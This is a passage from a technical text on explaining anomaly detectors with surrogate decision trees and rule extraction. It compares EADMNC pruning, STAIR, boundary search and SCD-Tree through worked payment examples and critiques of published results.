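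The two rules disagree because the printed test doesn't weight the drop in variance by the node's share of the data. Foreign payments make up half the data set, so the split lowers Q's variance term by 0.5 · 0.0049 = 0.00245, which is less than the 0.003 penalty for the three conditions. The printed test compares the full 0.0049 with the same penalty. For this node, the two rules disagree whenever λ is between about 0.0008 and 0.0016.

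The test overstates the effect of a split more in smaller nodes, by a factor of 100 in a node with 1% of the records. Suppose again that five of the ten night payments went to new recipients and scored 0.98, while the other five scored 0.82. The variance among the ten is 0.0064, and splitting them by recipient adds four conditions. At λ = 0.001, the printed test gives 0.0064 − 0.004, which is positive, so the split is kept. Measured over all 1,000 payments, the same split lowers the variance by 0.000064, so it would improve Q only if λ were below 0.000016.

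Anomalies are usually in small nodes, so the omission tends to protect the splits that an analyst wants to see. It also protects splits in small groups of normal records, and the resulting tree does not maximise Q, although López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues say that pruning does. Eiras-Franco and colleagues printed the same test with entropy, so the omission is older than EADMNC. The published results do not show whether the software includes the missing factor.

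Anyone implementing the method should decide which behaviour they want. To maximise Q, the analyst should keep the branches below a node only if

(node's share of the records) · (node's variance − weighted variance of the leaves below it) > λ · (conditions for those leaves − conditions for the node).

Because every leaf contributes separately to Q, working upwards with this test finds the pruned version of the tree with the best Q.

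The test needs to use the leaves that remain after pruning, not just the node's two children. In the earlier example of new and existing customers paying online or in a shop, splitting by either variable alone leaves the variance at 0.16, but splitting by both reduces it to zero. A tree with both splits has four leaves, which need eight conditions, and the test keeps them for any λ below 0.02. A test based only on the first split would measure no reduction in variance and delete the whole tree. The text of the 2022 paper describes passing the weighted variance up from the leaves, but the printed procedure omits this step.

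An analyst who wants to protect the anomalies can do so more openly by changing the target. With the payment scores clipped at 0.40, the night split removes all the variance (0.002475) and adds two conditions. At λ = 0.001, the split passes even the strict test.

### How far pruning shortened the trees

López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues pruned trees for 19 data sets. The full trees had between 24 and 32 segments, and the pruned ones had between 3 and 22. These are some of the results:

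| Data set | λ | Segments | Conditions | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (heart recordings) | 10⁻⁴ | 24 → 6 | 113 → 17 | 0.010 → 0.012 |
| German Credit | 10⁻⁴ | 26 → 5 | 126 → 12 | 0.001 → 0.003 |
| KDD99, full | 10⁻⁵ | 30 → 13 | 148 → 53 | 0.011 → 0.011 |
| KDD99, web connections (KDD-HTTP) | 10⁻⁸ | 32 → 3 | 160 → 5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ → 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network traffic, 2012 (IDS-2012) | 10⁻⁸ | 32 → 22 | 160 → 102 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ → 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

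Pruning can often remove many segments with little increase in weighted variance. Pruning the Arrhythmia tree removed three quarters of its segments and raised its weighted variance by about a fifth. On the full KDD99 data, pruning removed more than half of the segments with no visible change in the variance. But the weighted variance of the German Credit tree roughly tripled.

The last two rows have the same λ, yet one tree shrank to three segments and the other kept 22. The likely reason is that λ is an amount of variance, so its effect depends on how much variance there was to begin with. The 2022 paper does not give the overall variance, but it can be estimated. If the target was a rank between 0 and 1, clipped at a level c, as seems most likely, its variance is

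c³/3 − c⁴/4.

The clipping level was 0.010 for the web connections and 0.051 for the 2012 traffic, which gives overall variances of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. A condition therefore had to remove about 3% of the overall variance for the web connections, but only about 0.02% for the 2012 traffic.

By the same estimate, the pruned tree for the web connections removes roughly 60% of the variance in its target, and the one for the 2012 traffic removes about 85%. Readers need the overall variance to judge whether a reported variance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ is a good result.

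López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues reported the overall variance in their 2020 paper. For the 2012 traffic it was 0.105, and pruning the tree from 29 segments to 7 raised the weighted variance only from 0.048 to 0.049, so both versions explained a little over half of the variance. For the web connections, the overall variance was 0.843 and the pruned tree left 0.837, so its three tidy segments explained less than 1%. The full tree, with 15 segments, explained only 1.4%. Q can rank the versions of a tree, but the best of them may still be a poor explanation. The 2022 tree for the same connections probably did much better because its target was clipped, or because it could also use categorical variables, which the 2020 tree ignored.

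### Choosing λ by hand

In the 2022 paper, López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues adjusted λ for each data set until the share of records in the anomalous segments was as close as possible to the share of anomalies in the data. The final values range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴.

This procedure requires the true share of anomalies, which is usually unknown. An analyst could instead use the share that the detector flags, which suits a surrogate better because the aim is to imitate the detector. But matching either share doesn't ensure that the anomalous segments contain the right records. For example, a tree for the payments could match the 1% exactly by putting ten daytime payments in an anomalous segment.

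Some evidence suggests that the hand-picked trees failed to describe anomalies in some data sets. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues checked how many of the 400 most anomalous records in each data set ended up in a segment with an anomalous predicted score. All of them did in 13 of the 19 data sets, but none did in German Credit, the 2012 traffic or one day of 2018 traffic. Although the tree for the 2012 traffic had 22 segments and 102 conditions, none of its paths described the most extreme records as anomalous.

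### STAIR: purity per variable

Wang, Yan and Cao (2023), in *Interpretable Outlier Summarization*, argue that users can't be expected to tune such a penalty by hand. Their method, STAIR, replaces it with a quantity the algorithm adjusts as the tree grows. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Summarization via Human Interpretable Rules*, present the same method with a broader set of comparisons.

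STAIR trains on labels, not scores. It measures how mixed a segment is by its entropy,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of records with the anomalous label. The entropy is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if they are evenly divided. The algorithm tries to maximise

S = Σ n · (1 − entropy) / (Σ L + M),

where both sums run over the segments, n is the number of records in a segment, L is the length of its description, and M is a positive number called the stabiliser. The numerator measures purity and the denominator measures length. The user sets two limits: a maximum length for any one description, and a minimum F1 score for the tree as a whole.

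L counts variables, whereas EADMNC counts conditions, so the lengths published for the two methods are not comparable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tree that splits one variable twice, into the segments "below −2", "between −2 and 2" and "above 2". Each description uses one variable, so the total length is 3. EADMNC's count would be 5, because two of the paths have two conditions.

The stabiliser is needed because, when anomalies are rare, purity is high before the first split. Among the 1,000 payments, 99% have the same label, so the numerator starts at 919 out of a possible 1,000, and splits can raise it by at most 9%. After one split the total length is 2, and any further split would raise it to at least 3, an increase of at least 50%. With M = 0, the ratio would therefore fall and the tree would stop growing after one split, even if that split had separated none of the anomalies.

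A larger M makes the extra length matter less. For any candidate split, there is a value of M at which S stays exactly the same. If P is the current numerator, T the current total length, g the gain in purity and ℓ the added length, that value is

M = P · (ℓ/g) − T.

Any M above this makes the split worthwhile. Wang and colleagues prove that the smallest M that allows a split also gives the highest S. Since P and T are the same for all candidates, the split with the lowest ℓ/g, or the least added length per unit of purity gained, has the smallest M. STAIR makes that split, updates M and repeats.

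For the payments, both possible first splits add a length of 2. The split by night raises the numerator from 919 to 1,000, a gain of 81, and needs an M of about 23. The split by country gains only 10 and needs an M of about 183. STAIR splits by night, reaches an F1 score of 1 and stops. This result is mostly due to the labels, since any tree trained on them would also split by night first. One could adapt the method to scores by replacing entropy with variance, but the split by country would then come first again, because both splits add the same length.

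The length term matters further down the tree, where some splits add more to the total description length than others. If three variables describe a segment, splitting it by a fourth produces two descriptions of length 4 and adds 5 to the total, while splitting it by one of the three already used adds only 3. A split on a new variable therefore has to gain at least two thirds more purity to be chosen, so STAIR tends to reuse variables the reader has already seen.

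Wang and colleagues describe STAIR as optimal in each iteration, but the algorithm is as greedy as CART, so this doesn't mean the finished tree is optimal. STAIR can always raise M enough to allow another split that increases purity, so in practice the F1 threshold and the limit on length, rather than the objective, determine the size of the tree.

### How much shorter are STAIR's descriptions?

Both papers compare the total length of the descriptions when every method reaches a threshold F1 score of about 0.8. One main baseline is ID3, a classic tree algorithm that splits by entropy. The researchers started it at three levels and added levels until it met the threshold. The other is a pruned CART tree, which they grew to be as accurate as possible and then cut back until it was just above the threshold.

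| Data set | ID3 | Pruned CART | STAIR | STAIR compared with CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageBlock | 97 | 88 | 50 | −43% |
| Pendigits | 290 | 328 | 187 | −43% |
| Thursday-01-03 | 4,032 | 1,393 | 957 | −31% |
| Satimage-2 | 151 | 117 | 93 | −21% |
| Shuttle | 1,520 | 863 | 697 | −19% |
| Satellite | 1,263 | 471 | 442 | −6% |
| Cover | 6,616 | 4,869 | 4,657 | −4% |
| SpamBase | 1,546 | 1,043 | 1,017 | −2% |
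| Pima | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Mammography | 79 | 65 | 66 | +2% |

STAIR's rules are shorter than ID3's on every data set, and a quarter of the length on Thursday-01-03, a day of network traffic. But ID3 is a weak baseline because it grows its tree a whole level at a time, adding splits everywhere to fix errors in one place. STAIR's rules are clearly shorter than pruned CART's on half of the data sets and within 6% of their length on the other half. Of the five other baselines that Deng and colleagues tested, the closest was often CORELS, which learns an ordered list of if-then rules. On Cover, CORELS had a length of 4,689, compared with 4,657 for STAIR.

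An analyst who already has a CART tree can therefore get much of the benefit by pruning it carefully. However, nobody will read descriptions with a total length of 957, let alone 4,657. Only those for Pima, a set of medical records, would fit comfortably on a page, with a total length of 12. For complex data the researchers propose L-STAIR, which divides the records into groups and builds a separate tree for each.

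### Does the F1 score measure fidelity?

These results are relevant to surrogate trees only if the labels came from a detector, because F1 then measures how well the tree reproduces the detector's flags. If the labels were the true classes in the benchmark data, F1 would measure how well the tree works as an ordinary classifier.

Both papers say that STAIR uses a detector's output as training labels. Wang and colleagues don't name a detector in their experiments. Deng and colleagues name local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours, but don't say what they compared the tree's predictions with.

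The researchers probably measured F1 against the labels they used for training, whichever those were. They are unlikely to have trained on LOF's flags and then measured F1 against the true classes. A tree that imitates a detector can't be expected to match the true classes much better than the detector does, yet the researchers raised the F1 threshold as high as 0.95 on all ten data sets. These include SpamBase, where 40% of the records count as outliers. A detector that looks for isolated records would hardly agree so closely with an outlier class that large.

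The description of the method suggests that the labels are LOF's flags, but one of the case studies fits true labels better. In the Pima data, the "outliers" are patients with diabetes, and Deng and colleagues judge the rules by how well they match medical knowledge about the disease. The table is most safely read as a comparison of how briefly different methods can describe the same set of labels. That comparison is useful whichever labels were used, but it doesn't establish that STAIR reproduces a detector with an F1 of 0.8. The algorithm also computes F1 on its training data, so the score may be lower on held-out records.

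### Shortening the descriptions themselves

Once the segments are fixed, their descriptions can often be shortened without changing their meaning. If a path contains both "amount above 100" and "amount above 500", the first condition is redundant. STAIR already leaves such conditions out of its count, but EADMNC includes them.

Neither count notices when conditions on two different variables overlap. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues print this explanation for an anomalous network connection, which places it in a segment with 1.1% of the data:

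- down/up ratio at most 0.5
- mean gap between arrivals at most 13,729.5
- duration at most 940
- total length of the packets sent back at most 123.5
- longest gap between arrivals at most 602.5

Because a mean can't exceed a maximum, if the longest gap is at most 602.5, the mean gap is too, and the second condition adds nothing to the description of this segment. The split is higher up in the tree because it separates other records. An analyst who knows how the variables are related can remove such conditions by hand, then confirm that the shorter description selects the same records.

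Going further and listing only the variables would lose too much. Cao (2025), whose more recent system *OIE* generates rules for outliers, objects to such summaries because anomalies that involve the same variables can have different causes. A payment can be unusual because its amount is very high or very low, and "amount" alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Short descriptions with exact cut-offs can still mislead. One of STAIR's rules for the Pima data is "glucose above 150, insulin at most 10, body mass index above 40.2", which Deng and colleagues interpret as advanced type 2 diabetes with low insulin. But nearly half of the insulin values in that data set are zeros that stand for missing measurements. No measured value is as low as 10, so the insulin condition selects patients whose insulin was not recorded.

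### Setting λ or a length limit

λ is an amount of variance, so it is easier to choose as a share of the overall variance. For the payments, λ = 0.001 means that each condition must remove 3.8% of the variance in the raw scores. An analyst who multiplies all the scores by 100 has to multiply λ by 10,000 to get the same tree, but the share stays the same.

It is better still not to guess a value at all. As λ rises, the strict version of the pruning test removes splits one after another and never restores one, so there is only a short list of possible trees. For the payments there are three:

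| λ | Segments | Variance removed | Flagged payments in an anomalous segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0008 | 3 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| 0.0008 to 0.012 | 2 | 91% | 0 of 10 |
| above 0.012 | 1 | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The analyst can then choose the shortest tree that meets a requirement set in advance, such as placing at least nine of the ten flagged payments in an anomalous segment. This idea comes from STAIR, which fixes the accuracy first and then looks for a short description. It works for trees trained on scores as well as labels, and it takes little computation because the analyst grows the tree only once. On almost five million connections, training EADMNC's tree took 27 seconds on eight machines, compared with 101 seconds for the detector. The last column of the table should come from held-out records, with a further set kept for the final measurement.

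A length limit is easier to explain to the tree's users, but a tight limit on each description can make the whole explanation longer. When Deng and colleagues raised STAIR's limit from 2 variables to 12, with the F1 threshold fixed at 0.8, the total length fell because the algorithm had more ways to build a simple tree. With a limit of 2, some trees could not reach the threshold. The limit should therefore be the longest description a reader could still use, even if the analyst hopes for shorter ones.

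It may also make sense to apply the limit only to the anomalous segments. Both EADMNC and STAIR count the descriptions of all segments, including normal ones that an auditor may never read. In the three-segment tree for the payments, the descriptions total five conditions, but the auditor needs only the two that lead to the flagged payments.

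## Drawing boundaries around normal segments when no anomalies are available

A tree can separate flagged records from the rest only if its training data contain some, and often they don't. Many detectors, like ADMNC, learn from normal records alone, and the analyst may have no other data to train a surrogate on. A tree fitted to normal records can still group those with similar scores into segments, but it can't learn the boundary between normal and anomalous records.

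Suppose the bank had only the 990 daytime payments. CART would split them by country, into segments with mean scores of 0.10 and 0.40. It could not split by night, because the data would contain no night payments. When the first foreign night payment arrived, the detector would score it 0.90, but the tree would predict 0.40. A different tree would not help, because every leaf predicts an average of training scores. If all of these scores are below the threshold, all predictions are too. If the tree were trained on labels instead of scores, every record would have the label 0 and the tree would have a single leaf.

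Numerical variables have a related problem. A split such as "amount above €380" separates large normal payments from small ones, but the resulting segment has no upper limit, so a payment of €50,000 falls into the same segment as one of €800 and gets the same prediction.

Real detectors flag a few normal records, because users rarely set the threshold above every score in the training data. A tree can learn to separate these false alarms from the other records, but there are few of them and they may not resemble real attacks.

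*Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to close the open segments. A tree divides the normal records, and a box encloses the records in each leaf. A search then queries the detector to find how far beyond each box records still count as normal. The resulting rules describe normal records. A record that satisfies none of them counts as anomalous, so the explanation has no separate anomalous segments.

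### The Interior Clustering Tree

Normal data usually come in several kinds. For example, a server may handle web pages, email and database queries, and each produces traffic with its own typical values. One box around all this traffic would also enclose the empty space between the kinds, where an attack could fall, so the tree is meant to separate the kinds first.

Li and colleagues call it the Interior Clustering Tree. They treat the detector's output as the probability that a record is normal, so higher means more normal, the reverse of the convention used here. The impurity of a node is the Gini index,

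I = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the mean output of the records in the node. As in CART, the tree chooses the split that most reduces the weighted average of this quantity. Multiplied out, the reduction is

2 · (n₁/n) · (n₂/n) · (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the mean outputs on the two sides. This is exactly twice the reduction in variance that CART computes for a regression tree. The Interior Clustering Tree therefore chooses the same splits as an ordinary regression tree fitted to raw scores, and reversing the direction of the scores changes nothing. The tendency of such trees to divide the bulk of the data is a nuisance when the analyst is looking for anomalies, but here it is what the method needs.

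A node becomes a leaf when it contains a single record, when the outputs of all its records are within a small distance ε of each other, or when it reaches a maximum depth. A maximum depth of 15 worked best in Li and colleagues' tests. That allows up to 32,768 leaves, but they do not report how many rules they ended up with.

The stopping rule depends on the assumption that records with similar outputs are of the same kind, which need not be true. Li and colleagues argue for the converse, that records of the same kind should have similar outputs. If web traffic and email are equally typical, the detector gives them the same score, and the tree cannot use the scores to separate them.

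### From boxes to boundaries

Each leaf gets the smallest box that contains all of its records that the detector classifies as normal. For every variable, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among those records. The box is usually a poor estimate of the detector's boundary, because new normal records will often fall slightly outside the range of the old ones.

The search, which Li and colleagues call Compositional Boundary Exploration, treats one variable at a time:

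1. Pick several random points on the side of the box.
2. Sample more points near each of them, just outside the box, and query the detector about all of them. Keep the most anomalous.
3. Go to the midpoint between each old point and the new one, then take a step of fixed length in the direction in which the anomaly score rises.
4. Repeat until the detector flags one of the sampled points. The value of the variable at that point becomes the new bound.
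5. If the search reaches its maximum number of rounds and the score has hardly changed, leave the variable without a bound. If the score has changed noticeably, use the last point.

For example, a bank has only normal payments, described by amount and hour of day. Shop payments of €5 to €60, made between 9:00 and 19:00, all score 0.10. Rent payments of €700 to €1,100, made between 6:00 and 20:00, all score 0.30. The threshold is 0.5, as before. The tree splits at €380, halfway between €60 and €700, and the box around each kind of payment has that kind's amount and time ranges as its limits.

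For shop payments, suppose the detector's score rises by 0.01 for every euro above €60, and it starts flagging payments at €100. The search begins at €60 and samples a point at €70, which scores 0.20. The midpoint between the two is €65, and a step of €20 from there leads to €85. The next sampled point, at €95, scores 0.45. The midpoint is now €90, and the next step leads to €110. A point sampled at €120 scores 0.70, so the detector flags it and the search stops. The new bound is "amount at most €120".

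The score does not change for smaller amounts or at other hours, so the search sets no other bounds for shop payments. If a similar search for rent gives limits of €580 and €1,530, the whole description of normal payments is "at most €120, or between €580 and €1,530".

| New payment | Detector | Tree alone | Boxes | Boxes after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 at 22:00 | normal | normal | flagged | normal |
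| €90 at 13:00 | normal | normal | flagged | normal |
| €110 at 13:00 | flagged | normal | flagged | normal |
| €50,000 at 3:00 | flagged | normal | flagged | flagged |

The error in the third row is built into the method. The bound is the position of a point that the detector has already flagged, so the rule always accepts a strip beyond the true boundary. Shorter steps and closer sampling make the strip narrower but need more queries. (The example searches both sides of each box. As printed, the algorithm keeps only one bound per variable, which can leave the other side open.)

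If shop and rent payments both scored 0.10, the tree would not split, and a single box would run from €5 to €1,100. A payment of €400 would fall inside it, even if the detector flagged such payments. The search could not correct this, because it only covers values outside the box.

This search can also generate unrealistic records. It picks random values for all the other variables, so a point in network data might have a mean packet size larger than its maximum. If the detector flags such a point, the search stops at once and the bound stays close to the box. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

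The search also queries the detector many times, so each query needs to be fast and inexpensive. The recommended settings use six to eight starting points per side, and the experiments used between 50 and 350 samples around each. With 20 leaves, 80 variables, 8 starting points and 50 samples, one round takes 640,000 queries. This is manageable when the detector runs in the same program, where extracting rules from 4,000 records with 80 variables took about two minutes. It may not be manageable when the detector is behind a paid or rate-limited interface.

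To explain a flagged record, the analyst finds the leaf it falls into and lists the bounds it violates. In one published example, traffic from a denial-of-service attack fell into a segment whose normal connections had a mean packet size above 101.68, a mean gap between packets above 0.063 and a duration above 12.61. The attack's values were 57.33, 0.00063 and 0.00126. These values fit an attack that floods its target with many small, fast connections. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied these interpretations themselves and had not yet tested the rules on security staff.

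### How closely the rules matched four detectors

Li and colleagues trained four detectors on each of three sets of network traffic: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which learns a probability distribution over the compressed records), a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. Both the detectors and the methods for explaining them had access only to normal records. Attacks appeared only in the tests. The agreement between the rules and the detector was as follows:

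| Detector | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 98.35% | 99.54% | 99.96% |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.20% | 89.62% | 99.95% |
| One-class support vector machine | 92.75% | 99.29% | 95.11% |
| Isolation forest | 100% | 99.47% | 100% |

The weak case is the variational autoencoder on the 2018 traffic, where the rules found 99.97% of the attacks but accepted only 82.68% of the normal connections. They would therefore have raised a false alarm for about one normal connection in six.

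The team compared its rules with five other methods. Of those five, a decision tree trained on generated records that the detector had labelled had the highest average agreement, at about 67%. It reached 97.29% for the isolation forest on CIC-IDS2017 but only 14.37% for the variational autoencoder on the same data. The others were the box method of Barbado and colleagues, a tree extractor called Trustee, LIME with its local explanations combined into a global one, and a tree trained to imitate the detector's scores. The new rules had the highest agreement in all 12 combinations, but the margin is hard to interpret because most of the competing methods learn from flagged records and had few or none.

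The text of the 2023 paper is also more favourable than its tables. Li and colleagues write that the rules accepted at least 97.15% of normal records and had a robustness of at least 98.90%, where robustness is how often a rule set's output stays the same when a record changes slightly. These minimums apply only to TON-IoT, and the tables show 82.68% and 92.91% on the 2018 traffic. The paper also wrongly claims that the rules always found the largest share of attacks. Three of the other methods found slightly more for the one-class support vector machine on the 2018 traffic.

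The printed results for the one-class support vector machine on CIC-IDS2017 can't all be right. Both the new rules and Trustee supposedly labelled every attack and every normal record correctly, so their labels must be identical and must agree with the detector equally often. But the table lists 92.75% agreement for one and 53.9% for the other.

In *Ano2Rule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) republished the method with the same three tables and a fourth data set, CIC-IoT. Agreement on the new data ranged from 88.8% to 96.7%, and other methods did better for two of the four detectors. The 88.8% figure means little by itself, because a rule set that flagged nothing agreed with the autoencoder on 88.9% of the test records. Li and colleagues nonetheless write in the 2026 paper that agreement exceeded 95% on all data sets.

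### What the boundary search contributes

To find out which part of the method matters, the 2023 study removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Version | CIC-IDS2017 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and boundary search | 98.56% | 98.40% |
| k-means clusters (10) and boundary search | 97.31% | 98.02% |
| Boundary search without a tree | 97.35% | 97.84% |
| Tree and boxes, without a search | 96.52% | 6.47% |

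The tree adds about one percentage point on one data set and half a point on the other. Its main benefit is that, unlike k-means clustering, it produces segments with readable conditions. The search has little effect on CIC-IDS2017 but a decisive one on TON-IoT.

The boxes on TON-IoT seem to have been too loose rather than too tight, accepting every record, attacks included. The dataset has 309,086 normal records and 893,006 attacks. If the test set contained a fifth of the normal records and all the attacks, 6.47% of it was normal, which is exactly the agreement that the boxes reached. Such loose boxes are plausible because one unusual normal record is enough to stretch a box along a variable.

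If so, the search as printed can't have repaired them. The published rule accepts a record if it is inside the box *or* within the new bounds, which can only widen the accepted region. Requiring both conditions would not help, because the search looks for bounds only outside the box. Either the software differs from the printed algorithm or the team built the boxes differently for this comparison. The result is still good evidence that the lowest and highest normal values can be useless as boundaries, but it is weaker evidence for the search described in the paper. Anyone who implements the method from the text should check whether it reproduces the improvement.

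An analyst can keep extreme values from stretching the boxes by ignoring, for example, the lowest and highest 0.5% of each variable and starting the boundary search from there. Tests with contaminated training data suggest this is worth trying. When Li and colleagues added random noise amounting to 10% of the training data, agreement with the isolation forest fell from 98.76% to 51.48%. For the other three detectors, agreement at that noise level was still 96% or higher, and mislabelled attacks in the training data did almost no harm.

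### SCD-Tree and its Gaussian boundaries

In 2024, Zhang, Li and colleagues, including several members of the same team, followed with the Segmentation Clustering Decision Tree (SCD-Tree) in *Dissect Black Box*. They considered hard-edged boxes too rigid for data that vary, and replaced the search with a statistical estimate of each boundary.

The tree uses the same Gini index. Zhang and colleagues define p in one place as the share of records in one of the detector's output categories, but elsewhere they describe splits based on scores. The splits probably use scores, because almost all records in normal training data are in the same category and a tree based on categories would hardly split.

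Within each leaf, the method takes one variable at a time and fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value at any point from the values at nearby points and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The training records have the value 1 if the detector considers them normal and 0 if not. Two records influence each other according to the distance between them, by the factor

exp(−d² / 2l²),

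where d is the distance and l, the length scale, determines how quickly the influence fades. The method extends the range of the variable beyond the data, predicts the value at points along it, and keeps the longest interval in which the prediction is high and the uncertainty low. The ends of that interval become the bounds.

This produces closed segments without needing any anomalies, because the prediction drops towards zero as the distance from the data grows. But the position of the bound depends on the length scale, l. In the shop payments example, if we assume for simplicity that only the largest payment, €60, influences the prediction beyond the box, the prediction falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 1.18 · l from that payment. This puts the bound at about €84 with a length scale of €20, and at about €178 with €100. The detector's own boundary is at €100. The boundary search measures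 where that boundary lies, but this method, as printed, assumes a rate at which normality fades and never queries the detector about points beyond the data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the SCD-Tree with the same four kinds of detector. On CIC-IDS traffic, the tree's agreement was 94.31% with the autoencoder, 94.53% with the variational autoencoder, 97.04% with the one-class support vector machine and 99.66% with the isolation forest. Its agreement with variational autoencoders was above 99% on three other security data sets, 93.35% on credit card fraud and 84.21% on breast cancer records. Adding the Gaussian boundaries raised the tree's agreement with an autoencoder from 84.28% to 94.31%.

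Zhang and colleagues did not include the earlier search in their comparison, so these results do not show that Gaussian boundaries are better. On CIC-IDS traffic, the figures published in 2023 are higher for three of the four detectors, but the two studies divided the data differently.

The SCD-Tree at least produced few rules, between 13 and 23 per detector, with an average of three to five conditions each. These averages probably count only the conditions on the path through the tree, since every variable can have its own bounds and the CIC-IDS data have 80 variables. The complete rules would then be much longer.

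### The 2026 comparison

In October 2026, a different team, Fu, Wei and colleagues, published new figures for some of these methods in *IDSForge*. They argue for detectors that consist of readable rules from the start, and compare their own with four methods for explaining an existing autoencoder. The explanation methods could use only normal traffic and the autoencoder's decisions. The test data had the original mix of normal traffic and attacks. LEMNA and LIME both explain single records, so the team combined their local explanations into global ones.

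| Method | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | TON-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.89% | 15.17% | 13.42% |
| LEMNA | 16.94% | 16.06% | 14.21% |
| Trustee | 50.71% | 59.56% | 46.85% |
| SCD-Tree | 94.75% | 93.01% | 92.83% |

The SCD-Tree agreed with the autoencoder far more often than the others did, but still disagreed with it on 5 to 7% of connections. Fu and colleagues point out that for those connections, the rule an operator sees may not be the reason for the alert. They did not test the boundary search from 2023.

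This may not be an independent confirmation of the SCD-Tree's results, because some of the reported rates match those in earlier papers. Fu and colleagues also report what share of attacks and of normal traffic each method labelled correctly. For LIME, all six of these rates are identical to those that Li and colleagues published for an autoencoder in 2023, such as 78.89% and 0.14% on CIC-IDS2017, although the new study describes different input variables and a different division of the data. Trustee's two rates on CIC-IDS2017 also match the older ones, but with attacks and normal traffic swapped. The SCD-Tree's two rates on that dataset match those in the 2024 paper with the same swap. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the simplest explanation is that the team took some rates from the earlier papers instead of measuring them.

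The agreement figures have a related problem, because they match the formula for accuracy against the true labels. On CIC-IDS2017, with 20% attacks, all four equal 20% of the rate for attacks plus 80% of the rate for normal traffic, to the second decimal. The same holds on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 17% attacks. This accuracy equals agreement with the autoencoder only if the autoencoder made no mistakes. The range of 92.83% to 94.75% is best treated as a restatement of earlier evidence, at least until someone repeats the test.

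### What data each method needs

Barbado and colleagues had already built rules for one-class support vector machines from boxes around normal records. Their method clusters the normal records and draws a box around each cluster. If a box contains a record that the detector flagged, the method uses more and smaller clusters until no box contains one. Every rule is then perfectly precise on the data used to build it, so the team considers it unnecessary to measure fidelity.

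The method stops dividing a box once it contains no flagged records. For shop and rent payments, a single box from €5 to €1,100 would be acceptable if the data contained no flagged payment in that range, but one flagged payment of €400 would force the method to draw two boxes. A one-class support vector machine usually supplies flagged records, because the user sets a rejection rate that allows it to flag a share of its training data. A detector that rarely flags normal records does not supply them, so the method leaves its first boxes unchanged.

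This may be why the method did so badly in the 2023 tests, where it flagged almost no attacks for most detectors. Its results also depend on the set-up in ways that nobody has explained. The method was designed for one-class support vector machines. For that detector on CIC-IDS traffic, Li and colleagues measured an agreement of 7.25% and Zhang and colleagues 99.7%, even though the two studies report almost the same figure for Trustee.

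Trustee comes from a 2022 paper by Jacobs and colleagues on machine learning in network security. It takes a trained model and its training data, repeatedly fits decision trees to the model's predictions, and looks for a tree that reproduces them closely. Jacobs and colleagues designed it for classifiers trained on labelled examples of every class. To use it on anomaly detectors, Li and colleagues replaced the labels with the detector's predictions. When all the data are normal, the only examples of the anomalous class are false alarms, and a tree that separates those from other normal records has learned little about attacks. Agreement of around 50% in this setting is therefore not evidence that Trustee performs poorly when both classes are available.

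| Method | Flagged records in the data | Queries about new points |
|---|---|---|
| Barbado and colleagues | needed, to know when a box is too large | none |
| Trustee | needed, as examples of the anomalous class | none |
| Tree with generated records | not needed if the generated ones include anomalies | many |
| Boundary search | not needed | many |
| SCD-Tree | not needed | none, as printed |

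An analyst whose data contain a reasonable number of flagged records can use an ordinary surrogate tree and doesn't need these methods. With normal records only, the choice of method depends mainly on access to the detector. If the detector is easy to query, a search can locate the boundary. If the analyst has only a file of old scores, they have to assume a length scale or a fixed margin around each box instead.

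Neither approach can be checked on normal records alone, because rules that accept every record would pass with a perfect score, as the boxes on TON-IoT apparently would have. If the organisation has even a few dozen known anomalies, it may be better to keep them out of the training data and test the boundaries on them.

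## Reading the finished tree

A finished tree is a diagram of splits, but most readers want to know which records are in each segment, how many there are and what scores the detector gave them. The analyst has to turn the path to each leaf into a short description that answers these questions.

### From a path to a segment description

A path lists its conditions in the order CART added them, and it may test the same variable several times. For a numerical variable, only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit matter. The path "amount above €100, foreign, amount at most €2,000, amount above €500" becomes "foreign, amount above €500 and up to €2,000". For a categorical variable, each condition is a list of permitted values, and only values that appear on every list remain. Risca and colleagues describe the loom's anomalies in a similar form, as intervals on a few variables.

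The analyst then adds each segment's size, mean score, spread of scores and share of records that the detector flagged, all computed from the original, unweighted records. The first three rows below describe the full tree for the 1,000 payments. The last row describes the foreign segment in the tree that stops after one split.

| Segment | Payments | Mean score | Standard deviation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
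| Domestic | 500 (50%) | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Foreign, by day | 490 (49%) | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| Foreign, by night | 10 (1%) | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| Foreign (one split only) | 500 (50%) | 0.41 | 0.07 | 2% |

It also helps to remove each condition in turn and count the records that then qualify. Without "night", the description of the flagged segment covers 500 payments instead of 10. Without "foreign", it still covers the same 10, so the analyst could shorten it to "night". But the shorter version would also apply to domestic payments at night, which the data don't contain. The same gap affects the segment called "domestic", which contains only daytime payments. An analyst who knows about such a gap should mention it in the description.

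López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues generate descriptions automatically by transcribing the path that an anomalous record follows through the tree. The five conditions quoted earlier, one of which is redundant, come from a simplified transcription for network traffic recorded on 21 February 2018 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated attacks.

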